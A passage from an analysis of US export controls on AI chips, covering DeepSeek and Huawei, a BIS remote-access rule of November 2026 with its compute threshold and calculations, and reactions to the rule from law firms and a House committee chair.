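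Even if the controls led to better Chinese methods, the American lead did not necessarily narrow. When DeepSeek publishes a method that saves compute, American developers can apply it to a much larger stock of chips. But American companies don't share Huawei's gains when customers who cannot buy from Nvidia order from Huawei instead. Each of those orders helps pay for Huawei's next chip and adds a user to its substitute for CUDA.

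Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. That seems right on the available evidence, and it implies that the value of controls depends heavily on timing. If the next few years of AI development are decisive, a delay could be worthwhile even if it leaves China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Otherwise, the United States may have given up a market and some of its leverage over Chinese buyers for a few months' advantage. Nobody can yet quantify the delay, because Chinese laboratories have never been limited to the chips that the United States meant to allow them.

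### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

BIS tried to close the rental route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also repealed the unenforced control on model weights. BIS says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

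The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies, or companies from other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The calculation is simple:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

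An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 15,832 (1,979 × 8). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of these chips together exceed the limit, as do 334 of the newer B200s. Sites that share work over a network count as one, and so do all the restricted customers of a single data centre.

By DeepSeek's figures, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which a company with the 758 H100s allowed under the limit could complete in about five months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as large, would take nearly 13 years at the same speed. The limit therefore allows research and the training of a model like the best Chinese one of 2024, but not of a frontier model of 2026. A company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, but it would then have trouble using them for one training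 run.

Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not say who is renting its chips, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The duty also continues after the sale, according to WilmerHale. An operator that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence before it starts renting too many of them to a Chinese company. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them, so a video app can keep using rented chips to recommend clips.

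The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. According to the National Law Review (2026), it tightens requirements for foundries too, which must now get a licence to supply certain advanced chips to designers that the United States has not approved or authorised. This requirement addresses the kind of order through which TSMC ended up supplying Huawei.

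John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had been exploiting for years. The law firm WilmerHale was more critical. It doubts that BIS has the authority for all of the rule, since the agency had itself urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The firm calls the threshold "notably low", at less than half of what the abandoned 2025 framework would have let a company buy each year without a licence. It also notes that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence for "significant" computing power without defining the word.

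The sharpest complaint is about how BIS treats past deals. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company rented more than half of a foreign data centre's compute, and that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deals contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the idea that the prohibition had been there all along. Operators in Southeast Asia had built data centres on the understanding that renting was allowed. Nvidia had set a similar limit a few weeks before BIS's statement, telling data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

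The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia could in principle rent the same chips from an American provider in Virginia. This would not reduce the company's compute, but it would put its training runs on machines that American officials can inspect and an American company can switch off.
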